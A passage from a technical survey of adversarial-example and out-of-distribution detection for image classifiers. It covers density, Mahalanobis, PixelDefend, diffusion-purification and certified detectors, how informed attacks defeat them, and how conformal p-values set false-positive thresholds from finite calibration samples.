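| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.855 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.902 |

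These results suggest that the detector responds to more than the size of a change. But noisy images are only one kind of unusual but harmless input, and on SVHN the noise was not entirely harmless, since it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%. Feinman and colleagues did not choose an operating threshold, and none of the attacks they tested was designed to avoid detection.

### What the attacker knows

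Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including Feinman and colleagues' density and uncertainty scores, at three levels of attacker knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
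- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the parameters.

The density score failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. Any threshold that flags one of these denser images must also flag its original, so the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate on the originals by at most 20 percentage points. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector could catch no more than 21% of the adversarial images.

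Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, 92.4% of their adversarial images had a lower density than the originals. They used a version of the attack that changes few pixels, and it moved CIFAR-10 images by a Euclidean distance of 2.70 on average. Carlini and Wagner used a version that minimizes this distance, and on one undefended CIFAR-10 classifier a distance of only 0.169 was enough. Carlini and Wagner's classifier was also more accurate, at 91.5%. Any of these differences could explain the contradiction, so whether density drops seems to depend on the attack and the network.

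The density score worked better on MNIST, where it detected the zero-knowledge attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker, who optimized against both the classifier and the detector, still succeeded, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes. The attacker aimed for a density above the median of the training images. A threshold high enough to flag images at that density would be impractical because it would also flag at least half of the training images.

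The attack also succeeded, with the same distortion, when the attacker had only limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training data and the attacker the other 5%, which the attacker used to build a separate density estimate.

The uncertainty score was harder to evade, catching 75% of the zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first perfect-knowledge attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. After they changed the quantity being optimized, 98% of the attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distortion was about five times the usual amount but still invisible to a person. With limited knowledge, 90% of the attacks on MNIST succeeded, or 98% if the attacker accepted a distortion of 4.23. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors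 that they had not completely broken.

Their first attempt failed, which shows how easily a weak attack can make a detector look robust. Their own evaluation also has a gap, because they attacked the two scores separately even though Feinman and colleagues had recommended combining them. An image that passes one score may fail the other, so the separate results don't show how well the combined detector would resist attack.

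Another of the ten detectors checked for unusual activity in the directions of pixel space where the training images vary least. It worked on MNIST because those directions consist largely of border pixels, which are almost always black in normal digits but not in attacked ones. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared there. The attacked MNIST digits really were unusual, but their border pixels did not cause the classifier's errors, so an attacker could avoid changing them.

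Carlini and Wagner recommend that developers test on more than MNIST, use strong attacks that take the detector into account, and report the detection rate at an FPR of 1%. They point out that accuracy alone is not very informative, because a detector that is 60% accurate may be very useful if its errors are all missed attacks, but useless if it flags many normal images.

### Why the density of features need not fall

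The final layer of a ten-class classifier computes ten weighted sums of the features, and the label depends only on the differences between these sums. At most nine independent directions in feature space therefore affect the label. A density estimate also depends on the remaining directions, of which there may be hundreds.

Suppose there are 512 features, each class follows a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, and the boundary between two classes is 4 standard deviations from the centre of each. An attacker moves an image just across the boundary, leaving it 4 standard deviations from the centre of the wrong class in one direction and typical in the others. This raises its anomaly score by about 7.5 nats on average. But the scores of normal images have a standard deviation of 16 nats, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% catches only about 3% of such attacks. If the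 direction of the attack were the only feature, the detector would catch all of them.

The attacker can also move the image further in that one direction, to the centre of the wrong class along it. There the image has a slightly higher density than a typical image of that class, and the classifier assigns the wrong class with higher confidence.

Real attacks usually also disturb some of the other directions, and a detector can use this when the attacker ignores it. But an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that causes the error while keeping the remaining features ordinary. Training the classifier does not ensure that such images are rare, because it favors features that separate the classes, whether or not they reveal that an image has been altered. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) similarly attributes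 the failures of distance-based detectors to overlap between the features of normal and adversarial images.

### A Gaussian for each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the kernel estimate with one Gaussian per class. The Gaussians have different means μ_c but share a covariance matrix Σ, which is the average spread of the training features around their class means. The anomaly score is

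s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the feature vector. This is the usual Gaussian score for the nearest class, without the factor of ½, and is known as the squared Mahalanobis distance. Feinman and colleagues' kernel treats all directions alike, while here a given deviation counts for more in a direction where normal features vary little.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by showing that, if features follow them, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form that a standard classifier computes in its last layer. But other feature distributions can lead to the same class probabilities, so a well-trained classifier need not have Gaussian features.

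The full detector also nudges each input slightly in the direction that lowers its score, which tends to separate normal inputs from anomalies, and combines scores from several layers using weights fitted to examples of both. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair on which pixel likelihoods fail badly, the basic score had an AUROC of 0.939, and the full detector, tuned with SVHN images, had 0.991. When Lee and colleagues tuned it on adversarial images instead, the AUROC fell modestly to 0.955, but the detection rate at an FPR of 5% fell from 96.4% to 75.8%.

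They also compared their detector with one that combined Feinman and colleagues' density with the classifier's highest class probability. These are the AUROCs for one CIFAR-10 classifier, with each detector tuned either on the attack it then faced or only on the one-step attack, FGSM:

| Detector | Tuned on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | Same attack | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
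| Kernel density and confidence | FGSM | 0.835 | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

The 0.162 means that the kernel-density detector mostly ranked images from the iterated attack as *more* normal than unaltered ones. On a second CIFAR-10 classifier, the figure was 0.031. The likely reason is that iterated attacks make a classifier very confident in its wrong answer, so a detector that has learned to associate attacks with low confidence mistakes the attacked images for normal ones.

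The Mahalanobis detector generalized much better to unfamiliar attacks, but these attackers did not know about it. To simulate one who did, Lee and colleagues generated images from scratch to minimize the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to that class. The detector separated them from real photographs better than its competitors did, and Lee and colleagues concluded that it was robust. This was a weak test, because imitating normal features from scratch is harder than starting with a photograph and changing it slightly, as an attacker could.

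In a more demanding test, reported in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed CIFAR-10 photographs so heavily that people could rarely recognize them, while the classifier kept its original label with nearly full confidence. In a pilot with five participants, recognition fell to 8% at the largest change. With the threshold set on held-out images for a 5% false-positive rate, a Mahalanobis detector caught all the altered images, while scores based on the classifier's confidence caught none.

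When the attacker took the detector into account, the Mahalanobis detection rate fell to 0%. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time and changed the images by the same amount as before. A second detector, fitted to separate data, also caught none of these images, so the attacker did not need the detector's parameters.

At the same threshold, the detector caught 98% of ordinary adversarial images and 70% of SVHN images. Borji tested the informed attacker only on the heavily altered images, but his result undermines the idea that images far from normal data must have detectably unusual features. The detector's success against uninformed attackers also depended on the network. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it caught only 43% to 50% of the heavily altered images.

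A variant with a separate covariance matrix for each class at first seemed to resist the informed attacker, but its threshold had been set on the same images used to fit the Gaussians. Its FPR on held-out images was 77%, and a detector that flags most normal images will also catch many attacks. When the threshold was set on held-out images instead, the detection rate fell to 0%.

### Tramèr's reduction

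The failures above concern particular detectors, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general connection between detecting adversarial images and classifying them correctly. He compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier stays correct on 90% of images when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The second is that a detector is equally reliable against changes of up to 8 steps. The two claims are equivalent apart from the amount of computation involved, although the second may sound easier to believe.

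Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting the unaltered x counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects every image is not robust.

Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the received image x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
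2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust on x at distance ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

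The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker alters an image by up to ε, the midpoint between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust at that distance from the original, so the detector rejects the altered image if its label differs. This construction loses some accuracy because the detector may also reject unaltered images near a class boundary.

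Both constructions have to search a whole neighbourhood of images, which is intractable for a typical neural network. The theorem therefore does not prove that a fast robust detector is impossible, or even that it would lead to a fast robust classifier. Tramèr's case for scepticism also relies on the fact that the constructions need no additional training data, while evidence suggests that a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial images can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set but much less on new images. If data is the limit, extra computing at test time should not be enough to produce a breakthrough. But this is an empirical judgement, and researchers have constructed artificial data sources for which learning a robust classifier is possible but computationally hard. The theorem does not rule out an efficient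 detector for those sources.

Tramèr used the reduction to check the published results of 14 detectors. He subtracted each detector's FPR, share of missed attacks and ordinary classification error from 100% to get a lower bound on its robust accuracy. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than the best known at the time. Lee and colleagues' figures implied a robust accuracy of at least 81%, against 59% for the best classifier at half the distance. For Feinman and colleagues, the comparison was 43% against 36%, a gap small enough that it might not have raised suspicion without Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Tramèr's main explanation for the discrepancies is that most of the papers tested fixed attacks and took the results as evidence about all attacks.

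The results of the best methods with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem closely. A certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, and a certified classifier had 39% against changes of up to 4. The theorem does not directly cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

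### Recent detectors under informed attack

Researchers still use both density estimates, now often on features from larger models. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) describe detectors that apply kernel densities and Mahalanobis distances to the features of models trained to match images with text. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on medical images, a Mahalanobis detector handled typical attacks well but had lower accuracy and more false positives than a method that adds random noise and checks whether the prediction changes. The noise method is argued to resist informed attackers because an attack that survives noise is hard to make. Carlini and Wagner had faced a similar difficulty with dropout and overcame it by making larger changes.

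An alternative is to train the detector against informed attackers from the start. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep a classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, on images designed to fool the classifier while also challenging the verifier. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer, so it does not require estimating the density of the input or its features. They set a separate threshold for each predicted class at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out images. The false-positive rate was 5.1% to 5.6%, against a target of 5%.

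They then attacked the classifier and verifier together, once with a limit on the change to each pixel value, as in training, and once with a limit on the total Euclidean distance:

| Images | Limit on the attack | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% FPR | Detection rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each pixel value | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
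| SVHN | Each pixel value | 0.808 | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| SVHN | Euclidean distance | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | Each pixel value | 0.799 | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| STL-10 | Euclidean distance | 0.879 | 47.2% | 62.0% |

Under the per-pixel limit, the verifier substantially outperformed a Mahalanobis detector and other standard scores that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way, but it still missed most of the attacks at an FPR of 5%. The Euclidean results for SVHN show why Carlini and Wagner asked for detection rates at a low FPR. At an FPR of 5%, the verifier caught only 2.4% of the attacks, less than the 5% expected from flagging images at random, even though its AUROC of 0.715 was clearly better than chance.

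Tramèr's check gives no reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 result under the per-pixel limit. The detector has an FPR of 5% and misses about 61% of attacks, and the ordinary classification error is 7%, which together imply a robust accuracy of at least 27% against changes of up to 8 steps. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison already reached 79% against changes half that size, so his reverse construction would give a far more robust detector, though it would take too much computation to run in practice.

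## Image density models used as guards, and attacks on the likelihood itself

A detector built on a classifier's features protects only that classifier. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed guarding any image classifier with a density model of raw pixels, which doesn't depend on the classifier. They expected adversarial images to have a low density under the distribution of the training images, whatever the attack or the classifier it targeted.

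### Flagging an image by the rank of its density

Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and computed the density of every training image. A new image x gets a p-value from its rank among them:

p = (T + 1)/(N + 1)

N is the number of training images, and T is the number of those images with density no higher than x's. With 50,000 training images, an image less likely than all of them gets p = 1/50,001. Flagging images with p below 1% should give a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 1%. Strictly, the ranking should use held-out images, but the p-values of test photographs were close to uniform, so using training images introduced little error.

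The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, which a person can barely see. They systematically lowered the density the PixelCNN assigned to images, although it had been trained without attacks or the classifier. Song and colleagues published ROC curves but no operating threshold. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gave a threshold for a similar PixelCNN, which averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on test photographs. A threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension gave a false positive rate of 1% and caught 99.7% of adversarial images from an attacker who did not know about the detector.

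This result is far better than the same kind of model achieves on house numbers, most of which it would fail to flag. Smoothness could explain both results, because house numbers are smoother than photographs, while adversarial changes make an image rougher. Random noise of the same size also clearly lowered the density, although the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92% to 87%. The detector would therefore flag many noisy but harmless photographs.

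### Moving the image before classifying it

Flagging an image does not tell the operator what it shows. PixelDefend therefore has a second step, called purification, which looks for the most probable image within a small distance of the one received:

maximize p(x\*) subject to |x\*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Solving this exactly is intractable, so Song and colleagues go through the image one value at a time. They replace each value with whichever value within ε of the original has the highest probability under the PixelCNN, given the values already replaced. On CIFAR-10 they set ε to 16 steps. An unmodified classifier then labels the result.

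The value of ε must be large enough to remove the adversarial change, but not so large that every image drifts towards the same most probable image. A variant leaves an image unchanged if its density is already high, but Song and colleagues set the density cutoff using knowledge of the possible attacks.

These are accuracies on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the accuracy under the most damaging of the attacks tried, by the largest change allowed per pixel value:

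| Defence | Unaltered images | 2 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Training on an iterated attack | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| PixelDefend | 85–88% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| PixelDefend variant and training on a one-step attack | 90% | 81% | 70% | 56% |

The attackers knew the classifier's parameters but did not account for PixelDefend's purification. Song and colleagues also tried attacking the classifier and purification together. The purification has so many sequential steps that the gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. Generating 100 images took about ten hours, and none fooled PixelDefend.

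They also argued that it would be hard to find an image that fools both the density model and the classifier. The two were trained separately, so changes that raise the density should have little to do with changes that cause errors. But if the two kinds of change are nearly independent, an attacker can make one without undoing the other, and an image with 3,072 values leaves plenty of room for both.

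### Attackers who account for the density model

Uesato and colleagues tested this with an attack that searched for images that the classifier mislabels and the PixelCNN assigns a high likelihood. At the threshold of 4.68, the detection rate fell from 99.7% to 0%, and the adversarial images had higher likelihoods than the photographs they came from. The false positive rate stayed at 1%, so an operator monitoring only false alarms would not have noticed the attack.

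Purification with PixelDefend also failed. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy against attacks made for the undefended classifier, but 10% against a gradient-free attack on the complete system. They note that a longer search might lower the 10% further. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, approximated the missing gradients instead and measured 9%, compared with 46% in the original PixelDefend paper. The two teams got similar results with somewhat different versions of PixelDefend, so an error in either reimplementation is unlikely to explain the low accuracy.

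Athalye and colleagues also combined PixelDefend with a classifier trained on adversarial images, but the classifier was no more robust than it was alone. In their tests, a classifier trained this way kept an accuracy of 47% without a density model.

They found a more basic problem in Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Some images that the network can produce are themselves adversarial, so a perfect version of the method would leave them unchanged. With the actual method, the classifier still labeled 55% of adversarial MNIST images correctly, because the search for the nearest image is imperfect and disrupts the attack.

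### How far small changes move a likelihood

An attacker can also target the density model alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) first analyzes a linear flow, whose density is a Gaussian. If the Gaussian has the same variance in every direction, the most damaging change of a given size moves the input straight away from the mean. If the variances differ and the input is at the mean, the worst direction is the one with the least variance. A change of length ε from the mean in a direction with variance λ raises the anomaly score by ε²/(2λ) nats.

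In a 3,072-dimensional standard normal distribution, a typical sample lies 55.4 from the origin, and a detector with an FPR of 1% flags everything beyond about 57.1. Moving the sample outwards by less than 1.7 is enough to get it flagged, and this changes its values by only about 0.03 standard deviations each. The move raises the score by about 92 nats, whereas random noise of the same length raises it by little more than 1 nat on average.

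Pope and colleagues then attacked Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives average bits per dimension for test photographs that they altered to minimize the likelihood the models assigned them. Adversarial training used only altered photographs, and hybrid training used altered and unaltered ones in equal numbers.

| Largest change per value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Hybrid training |
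|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 1 step | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 steps | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 steps | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 steps | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

With ordinary training, the figures for changes of 2 steps or more exceed the 8 bits needed to store a value uncompressed. The figures for RealNVP, an earlier flow model, were less extreme. On celebrity faces, adversarial changes of up to 8 steps raised its average from 2.9 to 24.9, while random noise of the same size raised it to 5.8.

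The attack also works in the other direction. Pope and colleagues changed each value in an image of random pixels by up to 8 steps. The image still looked like static, but its score fell to 4.2.

They did not set a threshold, but the one for Uesato and colleagues' PixelCNN gives a rough guide. For a 1% false positive rate, it was 1.66 above the average score for normal images. If Glow's scores are spread equally widely, Glow's threshold would be about 5.1. A single-step change would then push the average photograph over the threshold, while the altered static would stay under it.

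### What adversarial training gained and cost

Adversarial training made the likelihoods far more stable, but raised the average for unaltered photographs from 3.4 to 4.7. Hybrid training kept most of the stability and raised the average by only 0.2.

Pope and colleagues derived this trade-off exactly for the linear flow. When the variance is equal in all directions, each round of adversarial training leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by 1 + α. After m rounds, an attack changes the log-likelihood by 1/(1 + α)ᵐ as much as it did before training, but the model also assigns lower likelihood to unaltered data.

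This gain does not improve a detector, however, because widening the Gaussian divides every squared distance by the same factor and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. An operator who recomputes the threshold gets exactly the same detector, which the same attacks defeat. Pope and colleagues note that training also fails against an attacker who adds one fixed pattern to every input, because the pattern shifts the fitted mean but not the covariance.

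A deep flow can change its ranking, so the gains in the table may be partly real. But by the same rough comparison, the hybrid model's threshold would be about 5.3, and changes of 4 steps would still bring the average photograph up to it. Hybrid training may also make adversarial images harder to detect, an effect that Pope and colleagues did not measure. PixelDefend detects these images because small changes lower their density, and hybrid training makes the model less sensitive to such changes.

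### Raising the density of a diffusion model

Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, studied a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Such a model gives a density for any image when run as a continuous flow. On 20 images, they tried six attacks that raise this density, and they measured each image's complexity by its compressed size as a PNG.

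No attack produced an image with both high likelihood and high complexity. Attacks with no limit on their changes produced images of nearly a single colour, which had a higher likelihood than the test photographs. Attacks that had to stay close to a photograph raised its likelihood by making it smoother. An attack that rewarded fine detail as well as likelihood failed to raise the likelihood of most images. Attacks confined to a region around random noise never reached the average likelihood of the test photographs.

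Serrà and colleagues had found that likelihood falls as complexity rises in ordinary images. Here the relationship held even when the attacker was free to look for exceptions, which is stronger evidence that the score largely measures smoothness.

One of Arvinte and colleagues' own examples gives reason to doubt their suggestion that subtracting complexity from the score would make it safe for detecting out-of-distribution inputs under attack. In the attack confined to a photograph's surroundings, the log-density rose by 1.16 nats (1.7 bits) per pixel value, but the compressed file shrank by only about 0.15 bits per pixel value. Serrà and colleagues' corrected score would therefore still have fallen by about 1.5 bits per pixel value, making the altered image look more normal.

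At a false positive rate of 1%, a strange image passes the guard if it is more likely than the least likely 1% of photographs, so an attacker doesn't need to reach the average density. Pope and colleagues' altered static was still less likely than the average photograph.

### Missed attacks and deliberate false alarms

At a fixed threshold, an attacker can make a strange or harmful input look ordinary, which lowers the detection rate, or make an ordinary input look strange, which raises the realized false positive rate. Most studies measure only the first kind of attack.

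Whether the second case counts as a false alarm depends on the detector's purpose. If someone has altered a photograph of a frog by one step per value, flagging it is correct for a detector meant to catch tampering but a mistake for one meant to catch unfamiliar content, because the photograph still shows a frog and a classifier may label it correctly.

The service described earlier has a detector that raises about 10,000 false alarms and 92 true ones on a million inputs a day. If an attacker sends 20,000 of the normal inputs and makes them all look strange, the false alarms rise to almost 30,000 and the realized FPR to about 3%. Raising the threshold may not help the reviewers. If the attacker's inputs have the highest scores, as images at 320 bits per dimension would, raising it enough to cut alarms back to 10,000 would remove every true alarm and leave only the attacker's.

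Rules that set the threshold from the incoming data add another weakness. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which some out-of-distribution detectors use, takes a batch of p-values and aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) reports that the procedure is not always robust to deliberate changes in the data. With a limit of 10%, it will usually flag nothing in a batch of 1,000 normal inputs. If an attacker gives 50 of them tiny p-values, the cutoff for the whole batch rises to about 0.0055, and the procedure flags those 50 and about five inputs that the attacker didn't change.

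### Diffusion models as guards

Diffusion models have largely replaced PixelCNN in purification. The defender adds noise to the image to mask the adversarial change, then uses the model to remove the noise. The best-known method, DiffPure, was originally reported to be 70.64% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack. A later evaluation with more accurate gradients put it at 46.84%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports a similar 48% under informed attack, and about 90% on unaltered images. The accuracy under attack is still much better than PixelDefend's 9% or 10%.

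Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that even the revised figures are too high. They prove that gradient-based attacks on such a system effectively target the diffusion model, so that the model itself turns the input into an adversarial image. They also object to tests that purify each image only once, because the noise is random and purification may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If it fails on an image 10% of the time, an attacker who submits that image ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. When Kassis and colleagues allowed for repeated attempts, the defence collapsed.

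*NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) used more noise and reached 44.23% on ImageNet with changes of up to 4 steps, 2.07 percentage points above the previous record. It was tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. DiffPure's original 70.64% also came from AutoAttack, so the new figure needs testing against attacks designed for the method.

Detection has mostly fared worse under informed attack. Some detectors of AI-generated images check how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three of these detectors, each on images from four generators, and their accuracy fell to nearly 0% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. Scores computed from a classifier can fail too. *TriScore* (2026) combines several of them, and at an FPR of 5% an informed attacker got 86% to 99% of images both misclassified and past the detector,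 depending on the classifier.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports an exception. The attacker tried to corrupt the predictions of a robot-control model that predicts future video frames before choosing an action. A detector based on the model's own denoising step separated normal from attacked cases with an AUROC of 1.0. An informed attacker could lower the AUROC below 0.5, but the measured corruption then fell from 0.279 to 0.064. The damage in this case consists of predictions that are abnormal under the model, so an attacker cannot hide it without reducing it. An attacker can change a classifier's label without making the image look unusual, which may be why the same approach fails for classifiers.

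Testing several inputs together can also help. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the classifier's features for a batch of incoming images with those for known normal images. It detected almost every batch of ten adversarial images with changes of up to 4 steps while controlling the false-alarm rate, and it withstood an attack designed against it. However, the test checks only whether the batch differs from normal data, so a harmless shift can also trigger it.

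### Detectors with a guarantee

A certified detector comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including untried ones. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents one that is guaranteed to reject every adversarial image within a chosen Euclidean distance ε of the original. The detector also rejects some normal images, and the proof does not limit how many.

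Such guarantees use a bound on how fast the classifier's output can change. Suppose the lead of the top class over any other class changes by at most L per unit of distance. An image with a lead above Lε cannot be within ε of an image the classifier labels differently. Refusing every image with a smaller lead therefore stops every attack that moves a correctly classified image by at most ε and changes its label. If L is a loose bound, the detector will refuse many normal images too. An attacker can also cause refusals by moving normal images closer to a class boundary.

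Other guarantees concern false alarms. The same paper describes an earlier method by Shumailov and colleagues, in which every flagged input is certain to be adversarial but some attacks get through. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies a limit on the FPR of a detector that keeps learning from its inputs. In a test of that limit, the attacker moved the features of anomalies towards those of their nearest normal neighbours:

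| Share of the distance moved | Average realized FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The average false positive rate never rose, but the detector ended up missing nearly every anomaly. The attacker changed features directly, which may be harder to do by altering real images. The attacker was not allowed to change normal inputs, so the certificate offers no protection against someone trying to cause false alarms.

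## Setting the threshold from a finite sample of normal inputs

When an operator computes a detector's threshold from a few hundred normal inputs, the FPR will usually differ somewhat from its target by chance, even if nobody attacks the detector. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this error is likely to be and how to allow for it. The results hold for any anomaly score, including the likelihood and all its corrections.

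### From ranks to p-values

Suppose an operator fits a score s to training data and then computes it on n calibration inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ a, where a is the target FPR. If seven of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as x, then p(x) is 8/1000, or 0.8%, and a detector with a 1% target flags x. PixelDefend's p-value has the same form, except that Song and colleagues ranked each image among the training images.

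Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give a short proof that the average FPR is at most a:

1. Take a new normal input and put its score together with the n calibration scores, which makes n + 1 scores in all.
2. If the new input does not differ systematically from the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to n + 1.
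3. The p-value is this rank divided by n + 1, so the detector flags the input if the rank is at most (n + 1)a. There are l = ⌊(n + 1)a⌋ such ranks, where the brackets mean rounding down. The probability of a false alarm is therefore l/(n + 1), which is at most a.

Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so they can only lower the FPR. The proof does not depend on the score distribution or on how well the model fits.

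The detector flags inputs that score above the l-th highest calibration score. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator matters when the sample is small. With 20 calibration inputs and a 5% target, leaving it out would set the threshold at the second-highest calibration score and give an average FPR of 2/21, or 9.5%. The full formula sets the threshold at the highest score, which gives an average of 4.8%.

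### Why one calibration set can miss the target

This proof averages over calibration sets as well as new inputs, but an operator usually has only one calibration set. If that set happens to have few high scores, the threshold will be too low for every input that follows. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with many researchers who each collect their own data. The method works on average across them, but that may not satisfy any one researcher.

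The spread has an exact distribution if the scores are continuous and the inputs independent. Replace each calibration score with the share of normal inputs that score above it. These shares are n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The l-th highest score corresponds to the l-th smallest share, which is the FPR the operator will get. It follows a known distribution:

FPR ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l)

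The mean is l/(n + 1). When (n + 1)a is a whole number, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)/(n + 2)). The table applies this to five combinations of sample size and target.

| Calibration inputs | Target FPR | l | Standard deviation of the FPR | Chance that the FPR exceeds 1.5 times its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 5% | 10 | 1.5 points | 6.5% |
| 999 | 1% | 10 | 0.31 points | 6.9% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.10 points | 22% |
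| 9,999 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.03 points | 7.0% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 100 | 0.10 points | below 0.01% |

With 199 calibration inputs and a 5% target, a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.5% or 6.5% would not be unusual. With 999 inputs and a 0.1% target, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the chance that the FPR exceeds x is (1 − x)⁹⁹⁹. That gives a 37% chance of exceeding the 0.1% target and a 5% chance of an FPR above 0.3%. On a million normal inputs a day, an FPR of 0.3% would produce 3,000 false alarms instead of the 1,000 the operator planned for.

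The smallest possible p-value from n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1). With fewer than 999 inputs, this is above 0.1%, so a detector with a 0.1% FPR target meets that target by accepting every input, including anomalies.

The relative error is typically about 1/√l. Keeping the error near 10% of the target requires an l of about 100, which takes 10,000 calibration inputs for a 1% target and 100,000 for a 0.1% target.

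### Allowing for an unlucky calibration set

An operator who wants the FPR to meet its target with high probability, not just on average, can choose a stricter threshold. For a single target fixed in advance, the Beta distribution gives the probability that the FPR exceeds the target at each choice of threshold. With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the usual threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the FPR exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets. Using the sixth-highest score instead reduces that share to 6.7%.

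The average FPR falls to 0.6%, and the detection rate also falls. In the one-dimensional example with anomalies from N(4, 1), the detection rate is 89% at an FPR of 0.6%, compared with 92% at an FPR of 1%.

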